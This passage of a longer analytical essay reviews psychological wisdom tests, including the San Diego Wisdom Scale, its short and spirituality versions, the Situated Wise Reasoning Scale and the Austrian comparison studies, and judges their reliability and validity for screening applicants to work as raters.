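The alpha for the original 24 statements was 0.72. *A Self-Compassion and Mindfulness-Based Cognitive Mobile Intervention (Serene)* (Al-Refae and colleagues, 2021) later reported 0.80 for the total but only 0.45 for the pro-social part, which covers keeping friends, helping when needed, treating others well and returning a stranger's dropped $20 bill. A shy but honest person might score well on the last two and badly on the first. As with Ardelt's scale, the least consistent part is the one about how people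 treat others, which is also the part most obviously relevant to moral labels.

### The addition of spirituality

Jeste, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Is spirituality a component of wisdom?*, added a seventh part to the San Diego scale. They started with 131 statements from six spirituality questionnaires, cut them to 14, and gave these, along with the original scale, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who came from the same labour market as many AI raters. The workers all had approval ratings of at least 90%. Of the 2,093 who took part, 297 (about one in seven) finished the whole survey in less than six and a half minutes, too fast for the researchers to trust their answers. After a few more exclusions, 1,786 remained. A company that tested applicants online would need a similar check for rushed answers.

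Four statements were selected for the scale. A person scores higher by agreeing that their spiritual belief gives them inner strength and that everyone is connected on a higher level, and by disagreeing that life has no overall purpose and that the soul does not exist after death. The expanded scale has 28 statements, and its total score is called the Jeste-Thomas Wisdom Index.

The evidence that these statements belong in a wisdom test is weak. Scores on the six original parts correlated with the total at 0.54 to 0.76, while the spirituality score correlated at only 0.29, even though it forms a seventh of that total. Alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.74 when the researchers added the spirituality statements. Only five of the 23 published definitions included spirituality, and the experts in the earlier survey thought a sense of a higher power characterized spirituality rather than wisdom.

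Jeste and colleagues' main argument for adding the new statements is that spiritual people also tend to have better mental health, so the statements may help the total score predict well-being. That could be a good reason for a psychiatrist to include them, but it doesn't make them a measure of wisdom.

The four new statements can change an applicant's score substantially. Someone who earns 4 points on each of the original 24 statements and 1 point on each of the new ones scores 3.57, while a believer who earns 4 points throughout scores 4.0. An employer who used the expanded scale would mark applicants down for their views on the soul, which in many countries would invite a discrimination claim. The original 24-item version avoids this problem.

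### Wisdom in seven questions

In *Abbreviated San Diego Wisdom Scale (SD-WISE-7) and Jeste-Thomas Wisdom Index (JTWI)*, Thomas, Palmer and colleagues (2022) used the same 1,786 workers' answers to make a seven-statement version. Picking one of the four statements in each of the seven parts gives 4⁷, or 16,384, possible combinations. The researchers used a computer to check how well each combination fitted a model in which all seven statements measure a single quality. The best five fitted about equally well, and the researchers chose among them partly by judging which had the most suitable content.

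The table lists the seven statements in shortened form, with the answers of an invented applicant, a thoughtful hospice nurse.

| Part | Statement | Nurse's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional regulation | Stays calm under pressure | 4 | 4 |
| Self-reflection | Avoids self-reflection (reversed) | 1 | 5 |
| Diverse perspectives | Enjoys diverse viewpoints | 5 | 5 |
| Decisiveness | Puts off major decisions (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
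| Social advising | Often doesn't know what advice to give (reversed) | 4 | 2 |
| Spirituality | Draws inner strength from spiritual belief | 2 | 2 |
| Pro-social behaviours | Avoids situations where others will need help (reversed) | 1 | 5 |

She earns 25 points, an average of about 3.6.

The seven-item test takes well under a minute, based on the researchers' estimate from earlier work of 5.5 seconds per statement. Its reliability is 0.74, compared with 0.84 for the 28-item version. (Both figures are omega, a coefficient that resembles alpha but makes fewer assumptions.) An applicant whose average over many sittings would be half a standard deviation above the cut-off would fail the 28-item test about one time in ten and the seven-item test about one time in six. Thomas and colleagues recommend the short version for research, where such errors largely cancel out across a big sample, but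 in hiring a single error can mean that an applicant misses a job.

The seven statements differ in how well they indicate what the set has in common. The best indicator is the statement about avoiding situations where others need help, followed by those about not knowing what advice to give and putting off decisions. The statement about enjoying diverse viewpoints is a much weaker indicator, and the one about spiritual belief is the weakest. So the shared quality is closer to being helpful, confident and decisive than to being open to other views.

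It may also be partly an effect of wording, since the three best indicators are all reversed statements. Answers to reversed statements tend to correlate regardless of content. For example, an inattentive worker who agrees with everything will look unwise on all of them. Jeste and colleagues had already found that the longer scale fitted their model acceptably only after they allowed for this tendency.

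### Why a correlation of 0.92 proves little

Thomas and colleagues found that scores on the seven-item and 28-item versions correlated at 0.92, and called the short scale an excellent indicator of the long one. UC San Diego went further in *Can Seven Questions Determine How Wise You Are?*, saying that the short scale can help determine a person's level of wisdom "with high validity".

The seven statements, however, are among the 28. Nobody took the short test separately. The researchers calculated both scores from one set of answers, so the correlation partly compares those answers with themselves. To see how much this matters, suppose that all 28 answers vary equally and that any two statements correlate at $\rho$ on average. The correlation between a total of seven and the total of all 28 is then

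$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+27\rho}{1+6\rho}}$$

If the statements have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 0 and the two totals still correlate at 0.50. If $\rho$ is 0.3, they correlate at 0.90. A questionnaire with 28 statements about love of football could easily reach 0.90 too, so a correlation that high doesn't show that a questionnaire measures wisdom.

The short version correlates with the long one at 0.92, so little is lost by using it instead. Both versions measure nearly the same thing, whether that is wisdom or mostly confidence or good spirits.

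There is some reason to suspect the latter. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 28-item scores correlated at 0.60 with resilience, 0.56 with happiness and −0.53 with loneliness. Thomas and colleagues note that the scale shares less than 25% of its variance with older wisdom questionnaires, so its correlations with them are below 0.5, weaker than the other three. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples, and in the first San Diego study the correlations with well-being were small. Wisdom may also make people happier. But a contented, sociable person with ordinary judgment has a good chance of scoring high.

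### What the brain adds

The San Diego researchers present their scale as the first based on a biological model of wisdom. When it came out, Jeste said that a person's level of wisdom is "dictated to a large degree by neurobiology" and that distinct brain regions govern its components. Empathy and altruism, for example, supposedly depend on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In the scientific papers, the researchers are more cautious and call the model "putative".

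Even if the model is correct, it adds little to the scale's validity. People taking the test rate statements about themselves, much as they do on Ardelt's scale, and nobody measures their brains. Factor analysis of their answers would give the same result whatever their brains were doing. Every stable trait depends on the brain in some way, and the prefrontal cortex takes part in so many kinds of complex thought that its involvement does little to distinguish wisdom from ordinary planning.

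Researchers have since compared SD-WISE scores with physical measurements. Thomas and colleagues cite one study of the brain's electrical activity, in which higher scorers responded faster when the task involved happy emotions, and another that linked higher scores to more varied gut bacteria. These results suggest that the scores reflect something real about people, but we would expect similar results if the scale measured cheerfulness or good health. Brain data would be better evidence that the scale measures wisdom if high scorers differed from equally happy low scorers in a brain process that separate experiments had tied to good judgment.

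### The paradox of self-rated wisdom

Both scales rely on people's descriptions of themselves, and wise people have a reason to underrate their wisdom, because knowing one's own faults and limits is part of being wise. As Glück points out, relatively unwise people may therefore describe themselves as wiser than wise people do. A questionnaire about sociability, for example, doesn't have this problem, because sociable people have no special reason to underrate how sociable they are.

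This can happen to the hospice nurse. She has sat with enough grieving families to know that there is often nothing useful to say, so she agrees that she often doesn't know what advice to give. She also agrees that she delays big decisions, because she wants to hear from everyone involved. If she thought less about such things and disagreed with both statements, marking 2 instead of 4, her score would rise from 3.6 to 4.1.

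SD-WISE is particularly vulnerable to inaccurate self-ratings because several of its statements are claims to competence, such as being good at perceiving how others feel, and most people judge their own abilities poorly. Ardelt's statements are mainly about attitudes, and a modest person can reject "Ignorance is bliss" without boasting. But negatively worded statements can also lower a wise person's score. One of Ardelt's reflective statements is about sometimes being too worked up to consider every way of dealing with a problem. This is true of almost everyone, but people who watch themselves closely are more likely to notice and admit it.

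The Austrian data show how favourably people describe themselves. Members of the general public averaged 3.60 on Ardelt's scale, well above its midpoint of 3, while the comparison group averaged 2.62 on the BWP, far below its midpoint of 4. If the scores followed bell curves, about 94% of people would be in the upper half of Ardelt's scale and only 9% in the upper half of the BWP. Glück's explanation is that most people are not very good at judging their own positive qualities.

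She is probably right, but the contrast alone does not prove it, because the midpoints mean different things. Someone who scores 3.6 on Ardelt's scale has mildly rejected a list of mostly foolish statements, which is only a small claim to wisdom, while someone who scores 4 on the Berlin test is halfway to an ideal answer that hardly anyone gives. Changing either standard would change everyone's scores without making anyone more or less honest. If everyone overrated themselves by the same amount, a company could raise its cut-off. The paradox is a worse problem because it can change how people rank.

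It does not seem to reverse that order altogether, since the Austrian wisdom nominees rated themselves higher than the public, at 3.82 against 3.60. But modesty could close a gap of 0.22 points. An average nominee who marked nine of the 39 statements one step more self-critically would fall to the public's average, and an average member of the public who rated themselves slightly more favourably would rise to the nominees' average. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 3.82 would fail about half of the nominees and pass nearly three in ten members of the public.

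## Wise reasoning about specific conflicts

Ardelt's scale and the SD-WISE both ask people to sum up years of behaviour in a few ratings, which vanity or excessive modesty can distort. People may find it easier to report honestly how they behaved in a particular argument last month. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, therefore studies how people reason about one situation at a time. He and his colleagues look for wise reasoning, which combines humility about one's knowledge, attention to change and context, interest in other people's perspectives and a search for compromise.

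Researchers measure wise reasoning either by having trained scorers grade what people say or write about a conflict, usually someone else's, or by having people fill in a questionnaire about a conflict of their own.

### Grading answers about other people's conflicts

For the first method, *Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) describes using invented newspaper articles about conflicts between groups in an unfamiliar country, and real letters to the American advice column "Dear Abby". In one letter, a woman complains about her sister-in-law, Dawn, whose parents died six years ago. Dawn has ordered an expensive headstone, written the epitaph herself, and expects her two brothers to pay their share. The letter-writer thinks the brothers owe Dawn nothing.

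An interviewer asks what will happen next, why it will happen that way and what should be done. Here is an invented answer:

> Dawn will keep asking, and her brothers may pay up or stop speaking to her. I can't tell from the letter whether she knows what they can afford. She probably feels she's the only one who cared about the grave. They could offer her what a plainer stone would have cost.

In one study, scorers graded each aspect of wise reasoning from 0 ("not at all") to 2 ("a great deal"). This answer might get 1 for humility, 1 for seeing that events could take different turns, 1 for considering Dawn's perspective and 2 for compromise. It might get 0 for recognising that the conflict needs resolving, because the speaker never says that the family's relationships matter. A person who says only that Dawn should have asked first and must pay for the stone herself would get almost no points,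 though many people would agree.

The method resembles the Berlin wisdom paradigm, and Glück classifies both as performance measures. But Grossmann's scorers don't grade knowledge of life separately, so someone with little experience can do well by being curious and cautious. Grading the answers takes as much work as it does for the Berlin test.

### The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale (SWIS) is a questionnaire that needs no scorers. As Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018) describe in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, people first recall a single disagreement with a friend or workmate from the past few months. They then reconstruct it by answering questions such as where they were and what they thought and felt. Earlier survey research had found that such details help people remember an event accurately.

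Next, they read 21 statements and rate how much they did each thing as the situation unfolded, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). The statements cover five facets of wise reasoning.

| Facet | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Others' perspectives | 4 | "Put myself in the other person's shoes" |
| Change and multiple outcomes | 4 | "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved" |
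| Intellectual humility | 4 | "Double-checked whether my opinion on the situation might be incorrect" |
| Compromise and resolution | 5 | "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us" |
| An outsider's viewpoint | 4 | "Wondered what I would think if I was somebody else watching the situation" |

The researchers average the statements in each facet and combine the five averages into one score, so that each facet gets appropriate weight.

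The researchers started with 46 statements, nine of them reversed. They dropped all nine because answers to them correlated due to their negative wording rather than their content. This avoids a problem that may affect the seven-item San Diego scale, but it also means that someone who marks 5 for every statement without reading gets a perfect score.

The scoring also rewards compromise whatever the conflict was about. An applicant whose colleague had been taking credit for their work may have been right not to look for a solution that satisfied them both, but would still lose points for it. Grossmann accepts that not every situation benefits equally from every aspect of wise reasoning, but SWIS scoring doesn't adjust for this.

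### The validation study

Brienza's team tested the scale on 4,463 people in ten samples. Of these, 3,195 were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 968 were students at Waterloo, and 300 came from Prolific Academic, another online platform. Most of the Mechanical Turk workers received 50 cents.

The researchers used the first sample, 404 full-time employees, to choose the 21 statements. In the second, they mixed in seven plausible-sounding statements unrelated to wisdom, and the original statements still formed the expected groups. They then compared several models of the scale's structure in four further samples. The best model, by the measure they used to choose, had five facets that all reflect one general quality. However, every model fitted acceptably, including one with no facets, so the case for a single overall score is stronger than the case for exactly five facets.

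The 21 answers agree closely with one another. Among the Prolific participants, Cronbach's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94, well above the figures for Ardelt's scale and the SD-WISE. People therefore describe a given conflict consistently, but alpha doesn't measure whether they would reason the same way in another one.

The structure was also much the same inside and outside North America. This is only a modest test of the scale across cultures, because about half of the Prolific participants lived in the United Kingdom or Ireland and only 5% lived outside those countries and North America. The University of Waterloo's *Wisdom Measures* page offers Chinese and German versions, but the facets may not form a coherent scale in another language, as the adaptations of Ardelt's scale showed.

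SWIS scores correlated with related traits, though mostly weakly. The highest correlations were 0.48 with a general habit of taking other people's perspectives and 0.42 with being observant of one's own experience. Openness to experience correlated at 0.19 and agreeableness at 0.12. In each sample, all the related traits together accounted for less than a quarter of the differences in SWIS scores, so the scale does not simply duplicate an existing personality test.

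### Whether people flatter themselves

People seem less inclined to flatter themselves on the SWIS than on global questionnaires, which ask what they are like in general. The Prolific participants averaged about 3.0 on the SWIS, the midpoint, but 3.5 on a five-point global questionnaire made up of statements from Ardelt's scale and two others.

Brienza and colleagues tested this more directly with four measures of bias:

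- Self-deception is overconfidence, which shows in strong agreement with statements such as "I never regret my decisions".
- Impression management is claiming implausibly good behaviour, as in "I never cover up my mistakes".
- The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people. Participants read about the tendency to judge oneself too favourably, then rated how prone they and the average American were to it.
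- Attribution bias is explaining someone's behaviour only by their character or only by their circumstances. Participants explained what people did in four short stories.

The table shows how these measures correlated with the SWIS, Ardelt's scale and two other global questionnaires, the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS) and the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI).

| Bias | SWIS | Ardelt's scale | SAWS | ASTI |
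|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception | −0.05 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Impression management | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Bias blind spot | −0.01 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Attribution bias | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

The SWIS does much better on the first three measures. People who scored high on the global questionnaires tended to present themselves too favourably and to think themselves less biased than others, which is a problem for tests of wisdom. Attribution bias doesn't separate the scales in the same way, because high scorers on both the SWIS and the SAWS were slightly less prone to it, as wise people should be.

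To find out whether the advantage came from the statements or from recalling a real conflict, the researchers reworded some of the SWIS statements as general habits and gave them to 501 students. Scores on this version correlated at 0.17 with self-deception and 0.30 with impression management, much like scores on the global questionnaires. This is good but not conclusive evidence that recalling a specific conflict helps, because the SWIS figures came from Mechanical Turk workers, who took a longer bias test than the students.

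All these people were research volunteers. The researchers reminded those who took the SWIS that their answers were anonymous, and nobody's payment depended on a high score. "Bias-resistant" therefore means resistant to the everyday habit of thinking well of oneself. But a job applicant has a reason to exaggerate, can easily see which answers are desirable, and could make up the conflict.

### Whether people reason as they say they do

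People may misremember how they reasoned even when they aren't trying to impress anyone. To check this, Brienza's team asked 240 people in March 2014, just after the referendum on Crimea, to read a summary of the conflict in Ukraine. They wrote down how the conflict might unfold, why, and what should be done, then used the SWIS statements to report how they had reasoned while writing. Two scorers graded the texts without knowing what the study was meant to show.

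The self-reports and the scorers' grades correlated at only about 0.19, although both concerned the same thoughts, minutes apart. Brienza and colleagues point out that self-reports and outside observers agree to a similar degree on other psychological traits. But people's self-reports about two very different conflicts, Ukraine and a quarrel with a friend, correlated at 0.44. Some of that agreement may come from how people see themselves or use rating scales, not from how they reason.

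### Wise reasoning and balance

Many theorists think that a wise person balances competing interests, so Brienza's team used balance as a criterion for the scale. In one test, people played a fishing version of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if they cooperate. SWIS scores correlated at 0.17 with choosing to cooperate. In a similar game about a shared pot of chips, the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance. No money depended on the choices in either game.

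People with higher scores also more often reported trying to solve the recalled conflict together with the other person (0.24) and less often reported retaliating (−0.13).

The strongest result concerned people's goals in the conflict. Participants rated how much they had wanted to influence the other person, for example by asserting themselves, and how much they had wanted to adjust, for example by going along with the other person's wishes. If $S$ and $L$ are the two ratings, the balance score is

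$$\text{balance} = \frac{S+L}{2} - |S-L|$$

Someone who rates influence at 4 and adjustment at 2 scores 1, which is the average of the two ratings (3) minus the difference between them (2). If they rate adjustment at 3 instead, they score 3.5 − 1, or 2.5. Scores on three global questionnaires explained 6% of the variation in balance, and adding SWIS scores raised this to 19%. In the same analysis, people with higher scores on Ardelt's scale balanced their goals less well.

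This result is less impressive than it looks. Participants cared far more about influence (4.1 on average) than adjustment (2.3), so almost anyone who was more willing to give way counted as more balanced. The researchers' further analysis confirmed that high scorers were more balanced because they had stronger adjustment goals. The SWIS statements about compromise also describe something close to wanting to go along with the other person, so the scale and the criterion partly measure the same thing.

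The links to other kinds of balance were weaker. High scorers divided the blame for the conflict more evenly and reported a more even balance between problems that work caused at home and problems that home caused at work. In each case, adding the SWIS to the global questionnaires explained only about two percentage points more of the variation. Overall, the evidence favours the SWIS over those questionnaires, but most of it compares how people describe their own reasoning with how they describe their own behaviour.

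### How much a person varies

A person's score for one conflict is a weak predictor of how they will reason in the next. In *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, 2016), people used an online diary on each of nine days to describe their most significant challenge, such as an argument or a stressful situation at work, and report how they had reasoned about it. The average correlation between scores from two different days was only 0.20.

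About 81% of the variation in scores came from the same person scoring differently on different days, and only 19% from differences between people. For considering other people's perspectives, the within-person share was 94%. By comparison, changes within a person account for about 65% of the variation in major personality traits, such as extraversion.

Other studies have found similar results:

- In Austria, researchers interviewed wisdom nominees on different days about hard experiences in their past. Their scores on different days correlated at just 0.30.
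- The Berlin group compared people's answers to three life problems, in an analysis that also included 33 measures of ability and personality. Scores on two of the problems accounted for only 7% to 25% of the variation in scores on the third.
- The 300 Prolific participants each took the SWIS twice in one sitting, about two different kinds of conflict, such as one with a friend and one with a relative. The two scores correlated at 0.29.

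When 290 people repeated the SWIS at least two years later, the correlation was higher, at 0.48. Brienza and colleagues suspect that some of them chose a similar conflict both times. If so, the consistency of people's scores depends more on the conflicts they choose than on the time between tests.

Some of the variation is predictable, because people report wiser reasoning in conflicts with friends than in conflicts at work, and in serious conflicts than in trivial ones. An applicant who happens to recall a serious conflict with a friend therefore has an advantage over one who recalls a trivial one at work.

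People also reason more wisely about other people's problems than their own. In experiments that Grossmann describes, participants imagined that either they or a close friend had suffered infidelity or betrayal. They showed more humility and more interest in other perspectives when the friend was the victim. Glück wrote in 2020 that she could probably give a wise-sounding answer to a stranger's difficult problem, but that in some family conflicts and pointless meetings she yells and slams doors, or would like to. A SWIS score describes how people reason when their own interests are at stake, so it may be a poor guide to a rater's work.

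People can reason differently about the same problem depending on how they approach it. In *Training for Wisdom*, for example, writing about oneself in the third person for a month led people to reason more wisely.

Such findings have led some researchers to question whether wisdom belongs to individuals at all. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that it is a property of people and their surroundings together. The diary study suggests that this goes too far, because people do seem to have a typical level of wise reasoning, even though one day is too short to measure it. People's averages for odd-numbered days correlated at 0.48 with their averages for even-numbered days. If wisdom depended only on the situation, we would expect little correlation between the two.

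### How many conflicts it takes to rank people

The formula that gave the reliability of a shortened test, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also works for a lengthened one. If scores for two conflicts correlate at $r$, the average of $k$ conflicts has a reliability of $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. With the diary figure of 0.20, two conflicts give 0.40 ÷ 1.20, or 0.33. Five give 1.00 ÷ 1.80, or 0.56, and ten give 2.00 ÷ 2.80, or 0.71. The next table compares these results with those for the two correlations that Brienza and colleagues used. (They give the correlation between different conflicts as 0.31 in this calculation, slightly above the 0.29 in their results.)

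| Conflicts averaged | Diary days ($r$ = 0.20) | Two different conflicts ($r$ = 0.31) | Two years apart ($r$ = 0.48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Psychologists often treat 0.70 as the minimum reliability for a score. Grossmann concludes from the diary study that reaching 0.70 takes at least nine observations, but the exact figure is 9.3, so a researcher would need ten. Brienza and colleagues recommend using at least two conflicts if they are similar and more if they differ. As a compromise, they suggest three conflicts of at least two kinds. Their correlations imply that reaching 0.70 takes 2.5 similar conflicts or 5.2 different ones, so a researcher would need three or six.

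None of the three correlations is ideal for predicting how a company's applicants would do. The diary study used a shorter and less reliable questionnaire than the SWIS, so 0.20 is probably too low. The 0.48 is probably too high for a range of situations, because people could choose similar conflicts both times. The 0.31 comes from a single sitting, in which a person's mood or habit of giving high ratings could have raised both scores. Still, 0.31 is the most relevant of the three for raters, whose cases vary widely.

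If scores follow a bell curve and a single conflict has a reliability of 0.20, ranking two random applicants on one conflict would put the person who typically reasons more wisely first about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Five conflicts at the diary correlation would raise this to 77%, and ten to 82%. Three SWIS conflicts of different kinds would also give about 77%. A company could use these scores to select wiser people on average from thousands of applicants, but not to say with confidence that one particular person is wiser than another.

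Asking about more conflicts also takes more time. The Prolific participants typically needed 20 minutes for two conflicts and some other questions, so ten conflicts would take over an hour and a half at that pace. Many applicants would struggle to remember ten conflicts from the past few months. A diary would solve the memory problem but delay hiring by more than a week. Averaging also wouldn't correct for an applicant who exaggerates every time, because a constant exaggeration doesn't cancel out.

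For choosing raters, it would make more sense to have every applicant answer the same five or ten letters like the one about Dawn's headstone. Nobody would then gain from having had a more serious quarrel, and applicants would be reasoning about other people's problems. The company would have to pay scorers again, and it would still need several letters because people's reasoning also varies from one stranger's problem to the next.

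## Do the tests agree with each other and with outside signs of wisdom?

Averaging over several conflicts makes a score steadier, but the score can still measure the wrong quality. To check for this, psychologists give the same people several wisdom tests and see whether the scores agree with each other and with some outside sign of wisdom, such as a reputation for it. Glück and colleagues made both comparisons in their 2013 study in Carinthia, a province in southern Austria.

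### The people and the tests

The researchers used newspapers and radio to ask the public to nominate particularly wise people, and did not let anyone nominate themselves. The public named 82 people, and 47 of them agreed to take part. Most of the 123 people in the control group came from a random sample of Carinthians, though only about one in ten of those invited accepted.

Participants gave two interviews about two weeks apart. In the first, they thought aloud about the Berlin life-review problem and then described a very difficult event in their own lives. In the second, they described a serious conflict. The researchers transcribed the interviews of the 47 nominees and 47 controls of similar age and sex. One panel of students graded the Berlin answers. A separate panel of 28 students read the accounts of the event and the conflict and gave each a single grade for wisdom, from 0 to 3.

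Participants also filled in three self-report scales, including Ardelt's 3D-WS and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (SAWS). In the SAWS, the psychologist Jeffrey Webster treats wisdom as a mixture of difficult life experience, emotional regulation, reflection on the past, openness and humor. Its 40 statements include "I have experienced many moral dilemmas" and "I can chuckle at personal embarrassments". The statements about life experience mostly concern what a person has been through, so someone who has had many difficult experiences can score well on these statements without having learned much.

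The third was the Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (ASTI), by Michael Levenson and colleagues. They define wisdom as self-transcendence, a state in which people no longer depend on possessions, roles or other people's opinions for their sense of self, and feel less separate from others. The Austrian researchers used 25 of its statements, such as "My peace of mind is not easily upset". Another, "Whatever I do to others, I do to myself", regularly confuses Glück's students. She suggests that such statements make sense only to highly self-transcendent people, which may stop others from claiming to be self-transcendent. But an applicant who wants a job may agree with a statement without understanding it.

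### How closely the scores agree

The table shows how the four tests correlated.

| | SAWS | ASTI | Berlin wisdom paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-WS | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| SAWS | | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| ASTI | | | 0.30 |

All six correlations are too large to be due to chance, but only the ASTI's correlations with the other two questionnaires are even moderately strong. Suppose a company gives 1,000 applicants both Ardelt's scale and the BWP, and lists the 200 highest scorers on each. If scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.25, only about 61 people will be on both lists, compared with 40 if both lists were random. With Ardelt's scale and the ASTI, about 97 will be on both. So even with the best-matched pair, most of the people hired using one test would not be hired using the other.

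A correlation of 0.25 is also hard to interpret as agreement about wisdom in particular because, as Glück notes, good qualities in general tend to correlate at 0.20 to 0.30. In the Austrian data, Ardelt's scale correlated at 0.33 with people's belief in their own competence and at 0.63 with how well they said they understood and managed their own emotions. Both correlations were higher than the scale's correlations with the SAWS and the BWP.

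Random error in the scores lowers correlations, so some of the disagreement could be noise. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable. If $r$ is the observed correlation and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the tests' reliabilities, then

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha_1\alpha_2}}$$

Cronbach's alpha was 0.86 for Ardelt's scale, 0.85 for the BWP and 0.90 for the SAWS. Correcting for the noise these values imply raises the correlation between Ardelt's scale and the BWP from 0.25 to 0.29 (0.25 ÷ 0.855), and the correlation between Ardelt's scale and the SAWS from 0.26 to 0.30. This kind of noise therefore explains almost none of the gap between the tests.

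Measurement error may explain more of the BWP's weak agreement with the other tests, because its reliability of 0.85 comes from a single problem and ignores how much a person's answers vary between problems. If answers to two Berlin problems correlated at only 0.30, as accounts of two hard experiences by the same person did in Glück's research, the corrected correlation with Ardelt's scale would be about 0.49. That is respectable, though each test would still account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. This explanation doesn't apply to the two questionnaires, which both ask people what they are like in general and still barely agree.

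Some of that disagreement arises because the statements cover different things. Webster's scale has a part called "reminiscence and reflectiveness", and Ardelt's has a "reflective" part, but despite their similar names, the two correlated at −0.16. Webster asks how often people think about their past and whether it helps them, while Ardelt asks whether they look at problems from several sides and see their own share of the blame. Someone who often goes over old grievances could score high on Webster's part and low on Ardelt's.

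Glück and colleagues sorted the contents of the four tests into personal wisdom, general wisdom and what they called other-related wisdom, which is concern for other people. They then ran a factor analysis on the parts of all four tests. The three resulting factors largely matched three of the tests (the SAWS, Ardelt's scale and the BWP) rather than the three kinds of wisdom. The factors correlated with one another at only 0.11 to 0.17.

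The researchers took this as partial support for their three kinds, since the SAWS is mostly about oneself, the BWP is mostly about life in general, and Ardelt's scale covers other people the most. However, each factor was more or less one test, so the analysis can't separate a kind of wisdom from a way of asking about it. The two exceptions were Webster's openness statements, which grouped with Ardelt's scale instead of the rest of his SAWS, and the ASTI, which belonged partly to all three factors. Glück and colleagues concluded that the ASTI captures what little the tests have in common better than the others do.

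### What the questionnaires have in common

The researchers also built a short questionnaire, the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale (BWSS), from the three self-report scales. They calculated a common factor from the scales' totals and kept the 21 statements that correlated most closely with it. Nine came from the ASTI, eight from the SAWS and four from Ardelt's scale. The BWSS had an alpha of 0.87.

None of the statements in the BWSS come from the cognitive part of Ardelt's questionnaire, which measures the desire to understand life. Many are about being at ease with oneself, such as having a sense of humor about oneself, keeping one's peace of mind and not worrying about what others think. In keeping with this, the BWSS correlated at 0.63 with managing one's own emotions but at only 0.21 with the BWP. The questionnaires seem to agree mainly about composure. Composure is useful in someone who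 has to read disturbing material all day, but an employer can't infer much about their judgment from it.

The researchers who developed the Brief Wisdom Screening Scale (BWSS) meant it as a quick measure for studies that are mainly about something else, though its name might attract a company that wants to screen people for wisdom. They point out that the scale doesn't represent any particular theory of wisdom.

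### One set of interviews, four theories

If the tests disagree because psychologists have different ideas of wisdom, then scorers who apply different theories to the same material should disagree as well. Glück describes a study that checked this using the Austrian accounts of difficult events. Trained students graded all 94 transcripts according to four theories: Ardelt's, the Berlin group's, the Bremen theory of personal wisdom, and the MORE Life Experience model. The MORE model, by Glück and the psychologist Susan Bluck, holds that people gain wisdom from experience if they bring certain resources to it, such as reflectivity and empathy. Untrained readers also graded the transcripts, using their own understanding of wisdom.

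| | Berlin | Bremen | MORE | Untrained readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ardelt | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Berlin | | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Bremen | | | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| MORE | | | | 0.77 |

The average is 0.72, or 0.75 without the untrained readers. Ardelt and the Berlin group had argued in print over their theories, but when scorers applied both theories to the same transcripts, the results agreed at 0.72. The tests built on those theories agreed at 0.25 among the same participants. So the theories have much more in common than the tests, and most of the disagreement must come from how evidence is collected and judged.

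Some of the agreement comes from components the theories share. Ardelt's theory and the MORE model both include reflectivity and empathy, and when Glück removed these from the MORE grades, the correlation between the two fell from 0.83 to 0.48. Part of that fall probably occurred because the remaining MORE grade rested on fewer components. But shared components can't explain all of the agreement, because the Berlin and Bremen criteria, the only two sets designed as parallels, had the lowest correlation of any pair of theories. More worryingly, a thoughtful, well-told story may make a good impression under any theory. If so, the scorers may have been agreeing partly about how eloquent the stories were.

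Wisdom scores correlate at about 0.75 when only the theory behind them differs, but at about 0.30 when only the event the person talks about differs. In the SWIS study that used the conflict in Ukraine, self-reports and scorers' grades correlated at only 0.19, even though the theory and the occasion were the same. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different studies and methods. But it suggests that a company should worry less about which theory of wisdom to adopt than about how many situations to ask about and whether to trust people's descriptions of themselves.

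Untrained readers' grades correlated at 0.62 with grades based on the Berlin criteria, which normally take six to seven days of training to learn. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, regard grading by untrained people as a valid way to assess answers, and several researchers now use it. A company could probably have ordinary readers grade several short answers from each applicant for the price of one full Berlin session. That might be a better use of the money, because people vary so much from one problem to the next.

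### The San Diego scale and other newer tests

The Austrian study predates both the SWIS and the SD-WISE. In their first study, the San Diego researchers compared the SD-WISE with the SAWS and a 12-statement version of Ardelt's scale. In an interview for Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom in the Brain*, Dilip Jeste said that the significant correlations with these scales supported the new scale's validity. But in a sample of 524, any correlation above about 0.09 is statistically significant, so the size of the correlations matters more. The team later reported that they were below 0.5. The SD-WISE may agree with the two older questionnaires somewhat better than they agree with the BWP, but the SD-WISE and the older two are all self-report questionnaires, which makes agreement easier.

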